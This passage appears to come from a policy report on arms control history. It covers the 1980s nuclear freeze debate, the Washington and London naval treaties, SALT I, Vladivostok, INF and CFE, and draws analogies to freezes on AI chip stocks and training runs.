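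Kennedy and Hatfield had suggested annual percentage reductions. If both countries cut their land-based missiles by 30 per cent, the Soviet Union would go from about 1,400 to 980 and the United States from 1,052 to 736, so the Soviet Union would still have a third more. Jackson and Warner's proposal was called a freeze, but it set an equal ceiling, which would have removed that margin.

### The advocates' reply

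Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel, two researchers at Princeton University, answered Reagan in *Physics Today* in January 1983. Feiveson and von Hippel, in *The freeze and the counterforce race*, estimated each side's strategic warheads as follows:

| Warheads in 1982 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| On land-based missiles | 2,152 | 5,158 |
| On submarine missiles | 4,656 | 2,558 |
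| On bombers | 2,570 | 313 |
| Total | 9,378 | 8,029 |

Reagan's comparisons concentrated on land-based missiles and the age of the weapons, where the Soviet Union did better. The United States led at sea and in the air. Soviet warheads were larger, however, and by Feiveson and von Hippel's own estimate their blast could devastate about 1.7 million square kilometres, compared with just under one million for American warheads. Freeze advocates did not need exact equality, and said the two arsenals were roughly equal overall. According to The Texas Observer (1982), the Defense Department's annual report for fiscal 1982 had used the words "roughly equal", though the Carter administration issued it just before Reagan took office.

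Freeze advocates also wanted to stop the weapons each side feared most. Feiveson and von Hippel wrote that the Soviet Union had, or would soon have, about 4,000 warheads that could destroy missile silos, four for each American silo. Reagan planned more than 10,000 new warheads that could do the same. Two-thirds of Soviet strategic warheads were in silos, compared with a quarter of American ones, so the Soviet Union had more to fear. Its leaders might decide to launch their missiles as soon as radar showed an attack, which would risk starting a war over a false alarm.

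The case for a freeze had a weakness that favoured Reagan. A freeze would have stopped American silo-destroying weapons that were still in development, but would have left the Soviet ones in place. Feiveson and von Hippel replied that a ban on missile tests would slowly reduce confidence in a first strike, which requires thousands of warheads to arrive accurately and on time. Retaliation requires much less precision. They calculated that even after a surprise Soviet attack the United States would still have more than 1,000 megatons, adjusted for the area that warheads of different sizes can destroy. The Defense Department had once estimated that 200 such megatons would destroy 72 per cent of Soviet industry. If they were right, the Soviet lead in land missiles was of little use, and so was the American programme to overcome it.

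They also thought Reagan exaggerated the problem of ageing. Most American missiles dated from 1970 or later, and the freeze would have allowed the US to replace its submarines. Bombers would become a problem only if the freeze lasted decades. The US Air Force still flies B-52s of the last model, delivered in the early 1960s, although it has since armed them with cruise missiles that a freeze would have prohibited.

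Reagan's view that the United States was behind and could recover helps explain why the two governments disagreed. Both seem to have expected American forces to improve relative to Soviet ones without a freeze, which gave Moscow a reason to accept one and Washington a reason to refuse. Freeze advocates disagreed with Reagan mainly about how much relative strength mattered, since they expected both countries to be safer without the new weapons.

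### Brezhnev's moratorium

On 16 March 1982 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, announced a freeze of his own. Time reported that he had suspended deployment of new SS-20 missiles west of the Urals until the two sides reached an agreement. The SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads, could reach any capital in western Europe. Reagan put the Soviet force at 300 intermediate-range missiles with 900 warheads. NATO did not plan to deploy American Pershing II and cruise missiles until late 1983, so it had none to freeze.

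Western reactions were scornful. A critic quoted in *West sees Soviet missile freeze as propaganda ploy* (Press, 1982) accused Moscow of wanting "to freeze the score for the rest of the game". The moratorium also left the Soviet Union free to add SS-20s east of the Urals, and the missiles were mobile. In November Reagan said the Soviet Union had continued to deploy the missiles despite its promise.

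In 1979, Brezhnev declared that a balance existed in Europe. Reagan said in a 1983 speech (transcribed by American Rhetoric) that the Soviet Union had over 800 warheads on intermediate-range missiles at the time and the United States had none. Soviet leaders reached a different total because they counted British and French missiles. Brezhnev's successor, Yuri Andropov, later offered to reduce the SS-20s to 162, the combined British and French number, if NATO cancelled its deployment. The offer would still have left the United States with no intermediate-range missiles in Europe.

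In May 1982 Brezhnev also proposed freezing the number of strategic weapons as soon as talks on reductions began. In October 1983 the Soviet Union asked the United Nations to endorse a comprehensive freeze much like Forsberg's. The General Assembly endorsed it by 84 votes to 19, with the United States opposed. Moscow risked little by making these offers if it expected Reagan to refuse, and nobody tested how much inspection it would have accepted.

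The two governments had held the opposite positions in 1964, when the United States proposed a freeze on the number and characteristics of strategic missiles and bombers. The Soviet Union refused because the freeze would have locked it into an inferior position. Each government favoured a freeze when it had finished building and its rival had not.

### The choices inside a freeze

Anyone who designs a freeze has to choose its date, what it covers, and whether the parties may replace equipment that wears out. Each choice can favour one side, even if the rules are the same for both.

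The date of a freeze determines which weapons each side may keep. If the two sides had frozen intermediate-range missiles in Europe in 1982, the Soviet Union would have kept hundreds and the United States none. A freeze in 1984 would have let the United States keep its first missiles there too. An AI freeze would raise the same problem of whether to count chips that companies have ordered for unfinished data centres as existing.

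A freeze can cover the stock of weapons, the production of new ones, or their quality. SALT I, for example, froze missile launchers but not the warheads they carried. One expert writing for the Federation of American Scientists pointed out that a halt to production would still let either side make a large number of warheads if both already had many tens of tons of weapons material.

Replacement matters because all equipment wears out. Even a warhead in storage needs fresh tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that decays by half every 12 years. A freeze that prohibits replacement slowly becomes disarmament, but if it allows better replacements, the arms race continues in the weapons it permits. Forsberg therefore allowed only replacements of the same type.

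These choices would have large effects on chips. Take again a leader with ten million reference chips and a follower with one million. The leader adds five million a year and the follower 100,000, or 2 per cent as many, which is McGuire's estimate for Chinese production. Suppose also that chips last five years, so that a fifth of the original stock wears out each year, and that the follower cannot import any. After three years, the stocks would be:

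| Terms of the freeze | Leader (millions) | Follower (millions) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock frozen, both replace all worn-out chips | 10 | 1 | 10 to 1 |
| Stock frozen, follower replaces only what it can make | 10 | 0.7 | 14 to 1 |
| No new chips for either | 4 | 0.4 | 10 to 1 |
| Each side's yearly production frozen at its present rate | 19 | 0.7 | 27 to 1 |

A freeze on the rate of production is the worst of these terms for the follower, because it makes only half the chips it needs to maintain its stock. Even a freeze on the stock would leave the follower further behind unless it could buy replacements, and American export controls now restrict such purchases. China would therefore have reason to ask for a guaranteed supply of chips as part of the freeze, and the United States would have to decide whether to relax the controls. Delaying the stock freeze by a year would also increase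 the leader's advantage from 10 to 1 to about 14 to 1.

The unit of measurement matters too. Suppose the treaty counted individual chips, and each replacement did the work of four old ones. After three years the leader would have replaced six million of its ten million chips, giving it the capacity of 28 million old ones. If the follower could obtain only old models, it would still have the capacity of one million. Measuring each chip's capacity against a reference chip would prevent this.

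A freeze on training larger models would affect quality, much as Forsberg's ban on missile tests would have. If each country were limited to the size of its own largest model so far, the follower's models would stay smaller. If both were limited to the size of the leader's largest model, the follower could catch up in size, but with a tenth of the chips it would need ten times as long for each training run at the limit.

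Reagan's supporters complained that Forsberg's freeze would stop the United States from improving its bombers while the Soviet Union continued to improve its air defences, which the freeze did not cover. A freeze on the size of training runs would also leave some improvements unrestricted. The leader could use chips it had reserved for larger models to experiment with better training methods, much as the leader under the test ban could keep improving its weapons in ways the ban did not cover. A follower that accepted a training freeze to stop the leader from pulling further ahead might therefore fall further behind anyway.

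## Fixed ratios and equal ceilings in past treaties

Besides freezes, governments have tried fixed ratios and equal ceilings. Japan accepted a warship ratio below parity in 1922 and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty. The United States accepted the lower limit on missile launchers in 1972, and within four months the Senate voted that the next treaty should set equal limits.

### The 5:5:3 ratio

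Navies of the time measured themselves by capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that carried the heaviest guns. At a conference that opened in Washington in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the main navies stop building them and keep roughly the proportions they already had. By the American count, that put Japan at 60 per cent of the United States and Britain. The treaty of 6 February 1922, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), set these limits:

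| | Capital ships kept (tons) | Ceiling for capital ships (tons) | Ceiling for aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,850 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 558,950 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 301,320 | 315,000 | 81,000 |

France and Italy each received a ceiling of 175,000 tons for capital ships. With a few exceptions, nobody could start a new capital ship for ten years, and after that a navy could replace only ships that were at least 20 years old. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The ceilings governed replacements, so the navies would reach the 5:5:3 ratio only gradually. At first Japan had 57 per cent of the American tonnage.

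Some of the exceptions came from a dispute over the battleship *Mutsu*, which Hughes wanted Japan to scrap. According to the history blog Naval Gazing (2018), Japan kept it by scrapping more of its older ships. In return, the Americans finished two similar battleships that were over 90 per cent complete, and Britain was allowed to build two new ones.

### Why 60 per cent could be enough

Japan's naval staff had asked for a fleet 70 per cent the size of the American one because its planners assumed that an attacking fleet needed a margin of about 50 per cent over the defender. At that ratio, the American fleet would be 43 per cent larger than Japan's (10/7 = 1.43), which was too small a margin for an attack, whereas at 60 per cent it would be 67 per cent larger (10/6 = 1.67), which was enough.

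Those figures compare whole fleets, but the American fleet would have had to cross the Pacific first, using up fuel and losing ships to breakdowns and attacks. If it lost a seventh of its strength on the voyage, its advantage over a 60 per cent fleet would fall to 10 to 7, the same as a full-strength American fleet would have over a 70 per cent fleet. The actual loss would depend on whether the Americans had a dockyard near Japan.

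Article XIX of the Washington Naval Treaty barred the United States, Britain and Japan from adding fortifications or naval bases, or enlarging existing ones, in a list of Pacific territories. For the United States, these included the Philippines, Guam and the Aleutians. Hawaii was exempt, but it is about 3,400 nautical miles from Yokohama. Britain could not strengthen Hong Kong, but it could build at Singapore, which lay outside the treaty's boundary at 110° east. Japan accepted the same restriction on Formosa, the Kuriles and other outlying islands, but not on its home islands. The United States and Britain also had to guard the Atlantic, whereas Japan could keep its whole fleet in one ocean. Japan could therefore defend its own waters with three-fifths of the American tonnage, though it could not have threatened California.

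The Americans knew how far Japan would compromise because Herbert Yardley's secret codebreaking office, the Black Chamber, was reading Japan's diplomatic telegrams during the conference. On 28 November Tokyo told its delegates that they could fall back from 70 to 65 per cent, and to 60 if they could not avoid it, provided that they got at least a standstill on Pacific bases. Hughes held out for 60, and Japan agreed in December. Without the codebreaking, Japan might have won a ratio five or ten percentage points higher, but it did get the standstill.

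The ratio was also better for Japan than an arms race would have been. Wikipedia's *Washington Naval Treaty* puts Japan's capital ships at 55 per cent of the American level when the talks began, but its economic output at only 18 per cent. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that the head of Japan's delegation, Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, recognised that the Americans would have to shrink their fleet in return. But his chief naval aide, Katō Kanji (no relation), thought that because the United States could build almost without limit, Japan had to prepare as thoroughly as possible for a war he considered inevitable.

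Domestic politics made the leading power, the United States, more willing to stop building warships. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* describes how Senator William Borah led resistance in Congress to continuing the wartime naval build-up. President Warren Harding, who had wanted a large navy, took up arms limitation instead. The United States could have outbuilt Japan, but it was not clear that Congress would pay for it.

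### The end of the ratio

The Washington treaty set no total for cruisers. It only limited each one to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, and the navies promptly built cruisers of that size. Japan valued them highly because it planned to wear down an American fleet on its way across the Pacific. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to limit them, but one in London in 1930 succeeded:

| | United States (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan's share |
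|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 367,050 | 69.8% |

The United States also agreed to finish only 15 of its 18 heavy cruisers by 1935, which gave Japan 72 per cent of the American level in that class for a few years. The signatories agreed not to start replacement capital ships until the end of 1936, though France and Italy kept a small allowance (the text is in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

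Japan had obtained nearly everything its navy had asked for in 1921, yet the reaction at home was far worse. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi accepted the terms over the objections of Katō Kanji, by then chief of the naval staff, who resigned. Opponents argued that the constitution gave command of the armed forces to the emperor, so the cabinet had no right to fix the navy's size against the staff's advice. In November 1930 a nationalist shot Hamaguchi, who died the following August. In 1931 the Japanese public learned from Yardley's book about the Black Chamber that the Americans had read their delegates' instructions in 1921. The army seized Manchuria that September. In May 1932 naval officers killed another prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, and over the next two years the navy minister forced leading supporters of the treaties into retirement.

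On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. It wanted to replace the ratio with a "common upper limit", or equal ceiling. The United States and Britain refused, and the Japanese delegation left the next London conference in January 1936. The remaining powers signed a weaker treaty that March, which limited the size of ships and guns but set no totals (text held by the National Library of New Zealand). From the end of 1936 no treaty limited the size of Japan's fleet. In 1937 Japan began building *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons.

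The terms alone cannot explain why Japan left, because they had improved for Japan. In 1922 Katō Tomosaburō, an admiral with great authority over other officers, had successfully defended a worse ratio, but he died in 1923. The limits suited Japan for most of the time they were in force because the United States did not build up to its own, and Congress authorised a fleet of full treaty strength only in March 1934. After the limits ended, Japan could not keep up. In 1940 Congress approved a naval expansion of about 70 per cent, and Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70 per cent of American strength in late 1941 to about 30 per cent in 1944.

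Katō Kanji's side had some good arguments. The American delay on heavy cruisers was about to end, and longer-range ships and aircraft were making the Pacific a weaker barrier. But most of the change was in who governed Japan and what they wanted from China. The ratio helped them because a published number below 100 per cent was a grievance anyone could understand, and the treaty's review conferences and expiry date gave them regular occasions to exploit it.

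### The launchers of 1972

The SALT interim agreement of 26 May 1972 was a freeze in form, but because the Soviet Union had more launchers, it put the United States in the position of the smaller power. The Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) gives the numbers:

| Missile launchers | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| On land | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| On submarines | 656 | 740 |
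| Total | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Maximum on submarines, if older launchers retire | 710 | 950 |

The United States therefore accepted 73 per cent of the Soviet total, slightly more than the share that Japan's naval staff had wanted in 1921. The count excluded several American advantages. In his memoirs, excerpted in the Ford Library's *The Vladivostok Summit Meeting on Arms Control*, President Gerald Ford listed a far larger force of long-range bombers, more accurate missiles, and MIRVs on almost half of those missiles, when the Soviet Union had deployed no MIRVs. He conceded that Soviet missiles had larger warheads.

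The Nixon administration defended the unequal numbers by comparing them with what would have happened without an agreement. According to the *Special SALT BriefNotes*, the Soviet Union was building eight or nine missile submarines a year and could have had 80 to 85 modern submarines in five years, whereas the agreement allowed 62. The United States could not have launched its next type of missile submarine before 1978, after the agreement was due to expire. Kissinger wrote to his deputy in a *Backchannel Message* in late May that the agreement "stops nothing on our side that we had planned".

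William Van Cleave, a former adviser to the American delegation, objected to this comparison in Senate testimony that July (reprinted in National Institute for Public Policy, 2022). He argued that the agreement's supporters were deliberately ignoring how much better the balance had been when the talks began in 1969. The Soviet Union did gain on the United States during the negotiations. But refusing to sign would not have restored the 1969 balance, so the administration's comparison was the relevant one for deciding whether to sign. Van Cleave's comparison is more useful for judging whether the United States should have negotiated differently or built different forces during the talks.

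Senator Henry Jackson rejected both the numbers and the idea that other advantages made up for them. He said the agreement froze the United States at a 4 to 1 disadvantage in payload, the total weight that each side's missiles could deliver. The Congressional Record (1972) reprints a Baltimore Sun editorial that quotes him as saying "you cannot freeze technology" and that in a permanent treaty "technology cannot substitute for numbers". The American monopoly on MIRVs lasted only until 1974, which supported his first claim.

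Jackson proposed that Congress ask the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. The administration supported him after he dropped a proposal that threatened to end the agreement if the Soviet Union built up its weapons. Voteview's *Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824* records that the Senate adopted the amendment on 14 September by 56 votes to 35. The amendment was only a request, but later presidents treated it as a condition because they needed the Senate's approval for any treaty. The military also wanted something in return for accepting the agreement. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The United States and SALT* (1979), the man who had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1972 said that the imbalance worried him deeply, but that he supported the agreement because Nixon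 had promised to modernise American forces.

### The equal ceiling at Vladivostok

The Soviet Union resisted giving up its higher number. The Reagan Library's *Study on US Soviet Summits, 1972-79*, a State Department history, describes the bargaining in the autumn of 1974. In October Brezhnev proposed limits of 2,000 launchers for the United States and 2,400 for the Soviet Union, and the next day he raised the American figure to 2,200. This time the count included heavy bombers. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko argued that Moscow deserved compensation for American nuclear weapons based in Europe and for British and French ones. Kissinger replied that Washington could not accept lower numbers unless it had an advantage elsewhere, for example in MIRVs.

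Kissinger's own proposal combined the two formulas. Both sides would reach 2,400 launchers and 1,320 missiles with MIRVs by 1985, but until the end of 1983 the United States would stay 200 below the launcher limit and the Soviet Union 200 below the MIRV limit. When Ford and Brezhnev met near Vladivostok on 23 November, Brezhnev suggested giving both countries the right to 2,400 launchers, with Ford promising in a letter to build only 2,200. Ford and Kissinger refused, saying that the American people would not accept unequal numbers. Kissinger added that a letter would not bind the next president. Brezhnev then consulted Moscow and offered limits of 2,400 and 1,320 for each side with no interim stage.

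Ford accepted, and the next day the two leaders settled how to count bombers. The State Department's *Aide-Mémoire* records the rules. Each side could divide its 2,400 as it liked among land missiles, submarine missiles and bombers, except that it could not build new silos. A bomber counted as one unit, but if it carried missiles with a range of more than 600 kilometres, each of those missiles counted as one. Brezhnev dropped his demand for compensation for the weapons in Europe, and Ford did not get the limit of 200 he had wanted on the largest Soviet missiles with MIRVs.

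Kissinger saw little military value in the equal number. Shortly before the summit he had told Ford that the United States could not reach even 2,200 without keeping obsolete weapons, but that Ford should insist on equality for political reasons. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kissinger told Brezhnev that the limit on large missiles was also mainly symbolic, and that he would bet any amount that the Soviet Union would not put MIRVs on more than 200 of them. The Soviet Union eventually put them on about 300.

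Equality did not satisfy the critics either. Jackson wanted 1,700 launchers for each side, and in a December poll Americans divided 35 to 34 per cent on whether the accord was a breakthrough. Aviation Week (1974) wrote that it let both countries do "pretty much what they already contemplated". The ceiling was slightly below the Soviet total and above what the United States intended to keep, so neither side had to give up much. Negotiators then argued for years over whether it covered American cruise missiles and the Soviet Backfire bomber. Carter and Brezhnev did not sign SALT II, the treaty based on the Vladivostok accord, until June 1979. It left the Backfire outside the ceiling in exchange for a Soviet promise to build no more than 30 a year. The Senate never approved the treaty. Both governments said they would respect it, but in 1986 Reagan stopped using its limits as a guide, citing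 Soviet violations (Federation of American Scientists).

### What each formula needed

Both formulas needed a unit that each side could count. The Washington treaty used "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. This favoured navies that had to cross oceans, since their extra fuel did not count. Tonnage was a fair guide to fighting power as long as the treaty also limited the size of ships and guns, but governments had to trust one another's figures. Launchers were easier to verify because each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite, but a launcher might hold one warhead or ten. At Vladivostok the negotiators tried to account for this difference with a second limit on missiles with multiple independently targeted warheads (MIRVs) and a conversion rule for bombers. The two sides then argued over weapons that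 neither rule covered.

Under a fixed ratio, the side with the lower limit also needs compensation in something the treaty does not count, and that compensation has to last as long as the ratio. Japan got an American promise not to build bases, which was part of the same treaty and expired with it. The United States got no such promise in 1972. It relied on its lead in warheads, which the agreement did not protect, and Jackson had reason to doubt that the lead would last. An equal ceiling needs less compensation, but what it leaves out can still favour one side. The law scholars Firmage and Henry considered the omission of American weapons in Europe, and of British and French forces, a short-term gain for the United States. The omission of payload favoured the Soviet Union.

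The hardest part was getting the lower number accepted at home. In 1972 the United States had more warheads, more bombers and better missiles than its rival, but the Senate would not accept a smaller number of launchers a second time. Japan's position was worse, because its navy really was weaker, in addition to having a lower limit. Brezhnev faced no elections and no independent legislature, and could drop Gromyko's claims for compensation within a month. A government like his may find it easier to sign for a lower number, but Hamaguchi's opponents were mostly officers and nationalists, who could punish him without an election.

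## When the larger side agreed to cut more

At Vladivostok in 1974 the Soviet Union gave up its claim to a higher ceiling, but the common ceiling was so high that neither side had to destroy much. In 1987 the Soviet Union agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. In 1990 the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact agreed to cut about nine times as many tanks, guns and aircraft as NATO.

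### The missiles in Europe

NATO responded to the Soviet SS-20 missiles in December 1979 with a "dual-track" decision, which the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* summarises. The allies would accept 572 new American missiles in Western Europe from 1983, and would meanwhile support American talks with Moscow on limiting such weapons. In November 1981 President Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped all its intermediate-range missiles. Moscow would have given up hundreds of working missiles in return for American missiles that had not yet arrived, and it refused. When the first American missiles reached Europe in November 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks.

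Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985, eventually accepted more than Reagan had asked for. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the two men signed on 8 December 1987, banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. It left missiles on ships and aircraft alone. National Security Archive (2019) gives the numbers destroyed:

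| | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range missiles (1,000 to 5,500 km) | 889 | 677 |
| Shorter-range missiles (500 to 1,000 km) | 957 | 169 |
| Total destroyed | 1,846 | 846 |
| Left under the treaty | 0 | 0 |

These totals include missiles in storage and understate the inequality. The Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit* counted 1,939 warheads on the missiles the two sides had deployed. The United States had 364 of them, one on each of its 108 Pershing II missiles and 256 cruise missiles. The Soviet Union had the other 1,575 or so, more than four for every American one. It eliminated the last of its 654 SS-20s in May 1991, according to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (2019).

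An earlier version of the deal would have let each side keep 100 warheads outside Europe, with the Soviet ones in Asia. Edward Rowny, an American negotiator, recalled in an account published by the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers that Japan and China both pressed Moscow to go to zero everywhere. The ban did not apply to China's own missiles. The two countries argued that zero would be easier to verify than some other number, and that Moscow could always move mobile missiles from Asia back to Europe.

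### Why Gorbachev accepted

The Pershing II frightened the Soviet leadership far out of proportion to its numbers. In an interview by Lifflander (2012, *Q&A*), Gorbachev said that deploying the SS-20 had been a mistake. It had allowed the United States to place missiles within five minutes' flight of Moscow, which he said was "like holding a gun to our head". American specialists thought the Pershing II could not reach Moscow from its bases in southern West Germany. Its published range of 1,100 miles fell a little short, but Soviet officials never believed that figure. The SS-20 could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska, so Gorbachev was giving up missiles that threatened America's allies to remove ones he thought could hit Moscow.

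The cost of the arms race was another reason the Soviet Union agreed to cut more. Shortly before he met Reagan at Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev warned the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, of "an arms race that is beyond our strength", according to notes quoted in Holloway's *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik*. In minutes that Der Spiegel published and National Review reprinted, he added, "We can no longer treat our security from a purely arithmetical standpoint." Andrei Gromyko, foreign minister when the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20s, called the deployment a major error.

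At Reykjavik the Soviet side would agree to remove the missiles only as part of a package that also restricted the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's programme for space-based missile defence, and the package failed. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, trace how Gorbachev came to drop this condition. Soviet scientists told him that SDI would probably not work, and two summits had made him less afraid of an American attack. His adviser Alexander Yakovlev then argued that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened Reagan and that only a separate missile treaty could lead to bigger cuts in strategic weapons before Reagan left office. The Politburo agreed on 26 February 1987. The two sides signed the missile treaty that year but did not conclude a strategic one before Reagan left office.

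The concession Soviet officers resented most was the Oka, a new missile known in the West as the SS-23. It had flown only 400 kilometres in tests, which put it outside the treaty. Secretary of State George Shultz insisted that the United States could deploy as many such missiles as the Soviet Union kept. Gorbachev gave up all 239 in a meeting that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, joined only after the subject had changed. The defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called the decision a "state crime". Gorbachev replaced him in May, after a West German amateur pilot had flown through Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square. Savranskaya and Blanton cite documents showing that a modified Oka could fly up to 600 kilometres, so Shultz's demand was more reasonable than the officers admitted.

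The treaty also left the Soviet Union with its advantage in tanks and artillery. Akhromeyev had drafted a plan in 1985 to abolish all nuclear weapons, reasoning that if the Americans ever accepted it, that advantage would count for more. Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger attacked the INF Treaty, saying that it took nuclear weapons out of Europe and left the larger Soviet armies in place.

NATO's deployment therefore gave Gorbachev something to gain in return for Soviet cuts, but it did not produce the agreement by itself. The two sides held no talks on the missiles for more than a year after they arrived, and Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, thought Reagan's belligerence had only hardened Moscow's position. The agreement also required a new Soviet leader who thought an unequal trade could still be worth making. As late as November 1987, the CIA's deputy director, Robert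 Gates, predicted that Gorbachev would agree only to reductions that protected Soviet advantages.

### Tanks, artillery and aircraft

Gorbachev began to give up his side's advantage in conventional forces without a treaty and without asking for anything in return. In his *Speech to the United Nations, 1988*, on 7 December, he announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people within two years and withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. Those six were more than 40 per cent of the Soviet tank divisions in Eastern Europe, by the calculation in the Los Angeles Times' *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts*. Even so, a British minister told Parliament a week later that the Warsaw Pact's lead in tanks and artillery would fall only from about 3 to 1 to about 2.5 to 1 (Hansard, 1988).

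Negotiations on the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) opened in March 1989 and took 20 months, after 15 years of earlier talks in Vienna had failed. The treaty, signed on 19 November 1990, set equal ceilings for NATO and the Warsaw Pact between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. In a 1991 memorandum, the Congressional Budget Office calculated what each alliance would have to destroy. Adding the Pact's cuts to its ceilings gives its holdings before the treaty. The memorandum was printed with Woolsey's *CFE Treaty Called "Some Reasonable and Decent Fences"*, a speech by the chief American negotiator.

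| | Ceiling for each alliance | Warsaw Pact held | Pact cut | NATO held | NATO cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 33,191 | 13,191 | 22,757 | 3,615 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 42,949 | 12,949 | 28,197 | 0 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 26,953 | 6,953 | 18,404 | 118 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 8,372 | 1,572 | 5,531 | 0 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | Under 2,000 | 0 | 1,685 | 0 |

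NATO's members set national limits that added up to slightly less than the ceilings, so the alliance cut some artillery it could have kept. The figures exclude East Germany's weapons, which passed to NATO when Germany united in October 1990. The budget office assumed Germany would destroy them.

The Soviet Union reduced the cuts it had to make by moving large numbers of weapons east of the Urals, outside the treaty area, before it signed. It then declared three army divisions to be naval forces, which it said exempted some 3,500 tanks, armoured vehicles and guns. No other signatory accepted this, and the United States held up ratification. Russia promised in 1996 to destroy the equipment beyond the Urals and in the naval units by 2000, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

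### What the larger side obtained

In 1987 the Soviet Union got the United States to give up its Pershing II missiles. The Soviet gains from the 1990 treaty on conventional forces are harder to count, since NATO gave up little. Moscow obtained the right to inspect NATO's bases and a legal limit on the army of a united Germany, which later scrapped more weapons than any other NATO member. It could also spend less on its own forces. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty* (2023), Soviet officers thought NATO should at least have cut its navies, where it was stronger, but they accepted the treaty as a political necessity.

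By then the Warsaw Pact's advantage was already disappearing. The Congressional Budget Office compared ground forces in central Europe by quality as well as numbers, and found that the Pact led NATO by 1.5 to 1 in 1988. Gorbachev's unilateral cuts and German unification lowered that to 1.2 to 1 before the treaty cut any forces. Once the other members stopped being usable allies, the Soviet Union alone was level with NATO, and the treaty would leave NATO ahead by 1.7 to 1. The encyclopedia entry *CFE Treaty* says such an unequal outcome would have been inconceivable if the Cold War had not been nearly over.

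The Soviet Union had already built more missiles and tanks, an advantage it could trade away by destroying them. The American advantage was faster progress, which limits on the number of weapons did not affect. Soviet officials knew this. A paper prepared for Reykjavik, which Holloway reproduces, put the Soviet Union four to five years behind the United States in space-based missile defence and attributed the gap to poorer electronics and computers. It also warned that a very low limit on the size of nuclear tests would favour the Americans, whose computers and laboratories were better.

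A state that has more weapons but is advancing more slowly has good reason to bargain away its lead early, because that lead will shrink anyway and costs money to maintain. The other side loses little by agreeing to equal numbers, since it expects to have better weapons. The equal ceilings agreed in 1990 therefore suited NATO, whose aircraft and tanks were generally more advanced.

### How the two treaties ended

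The State Department reported each year from 2014 to 2018 that Russia was breaking the INF Treaty. The United States said Russia's 9M729 ground-launched cruise missile could fly more than 500 kilometres, and Russia said it could not. Russia accused the United States of building missile defence launchers in Romania that could fire cruise missiles. The United States gave notice in February 2019 and left the treaty on 2 August. It had destroyed its old missiles but still knew how to build new ones, and sixteen days later it tested a ground-launched missile with a range the treaty had banned.

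China's absence gave both countries a reason to leave. Russia had complained since the mid-2000s that its neighbours could build missiles that it could not. In 2007 Russia and the United States jointly invited other states to join the ban, but none of the states that mattered did. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress that about 95 per cent of China's missiles would have violated the treaty if China had been a member. President Trump cited both the Russian missile and China when he announced the withdrawal.

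The CFE treaty lasted less well because it was a bargain between two alliances, one of which dissolved within eight months of signing. The signatories agreed in 1999 to replace the alliance ceilings with national ones, but NATO members would not ratify the change until Russia withdrew its forces from Georgia and Moldova. Meanwhile Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia joined NATO without being bound by any CFE limits. Russia suspended its participation in December 2007. It announced its withdrawal in May 2023, during its invasion of Ukraine, and left on 7 November. NATO's members responded by suspending the treaty.

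There is some evidence that the unequal cuts contributed to both failures. Russia, which had cut more under the INF Treaty, was the side that broke it. The Oka remained a grievance in Russian memoirs, and a Soviet general who had worked on the talks titled his memoir *From Disarmament to Capitulation*. Russia also objected for years to the CFE treaty's "flank" limits, which restricted where Russia and Ukraine, but no other countries, could station weapons on their own territory.

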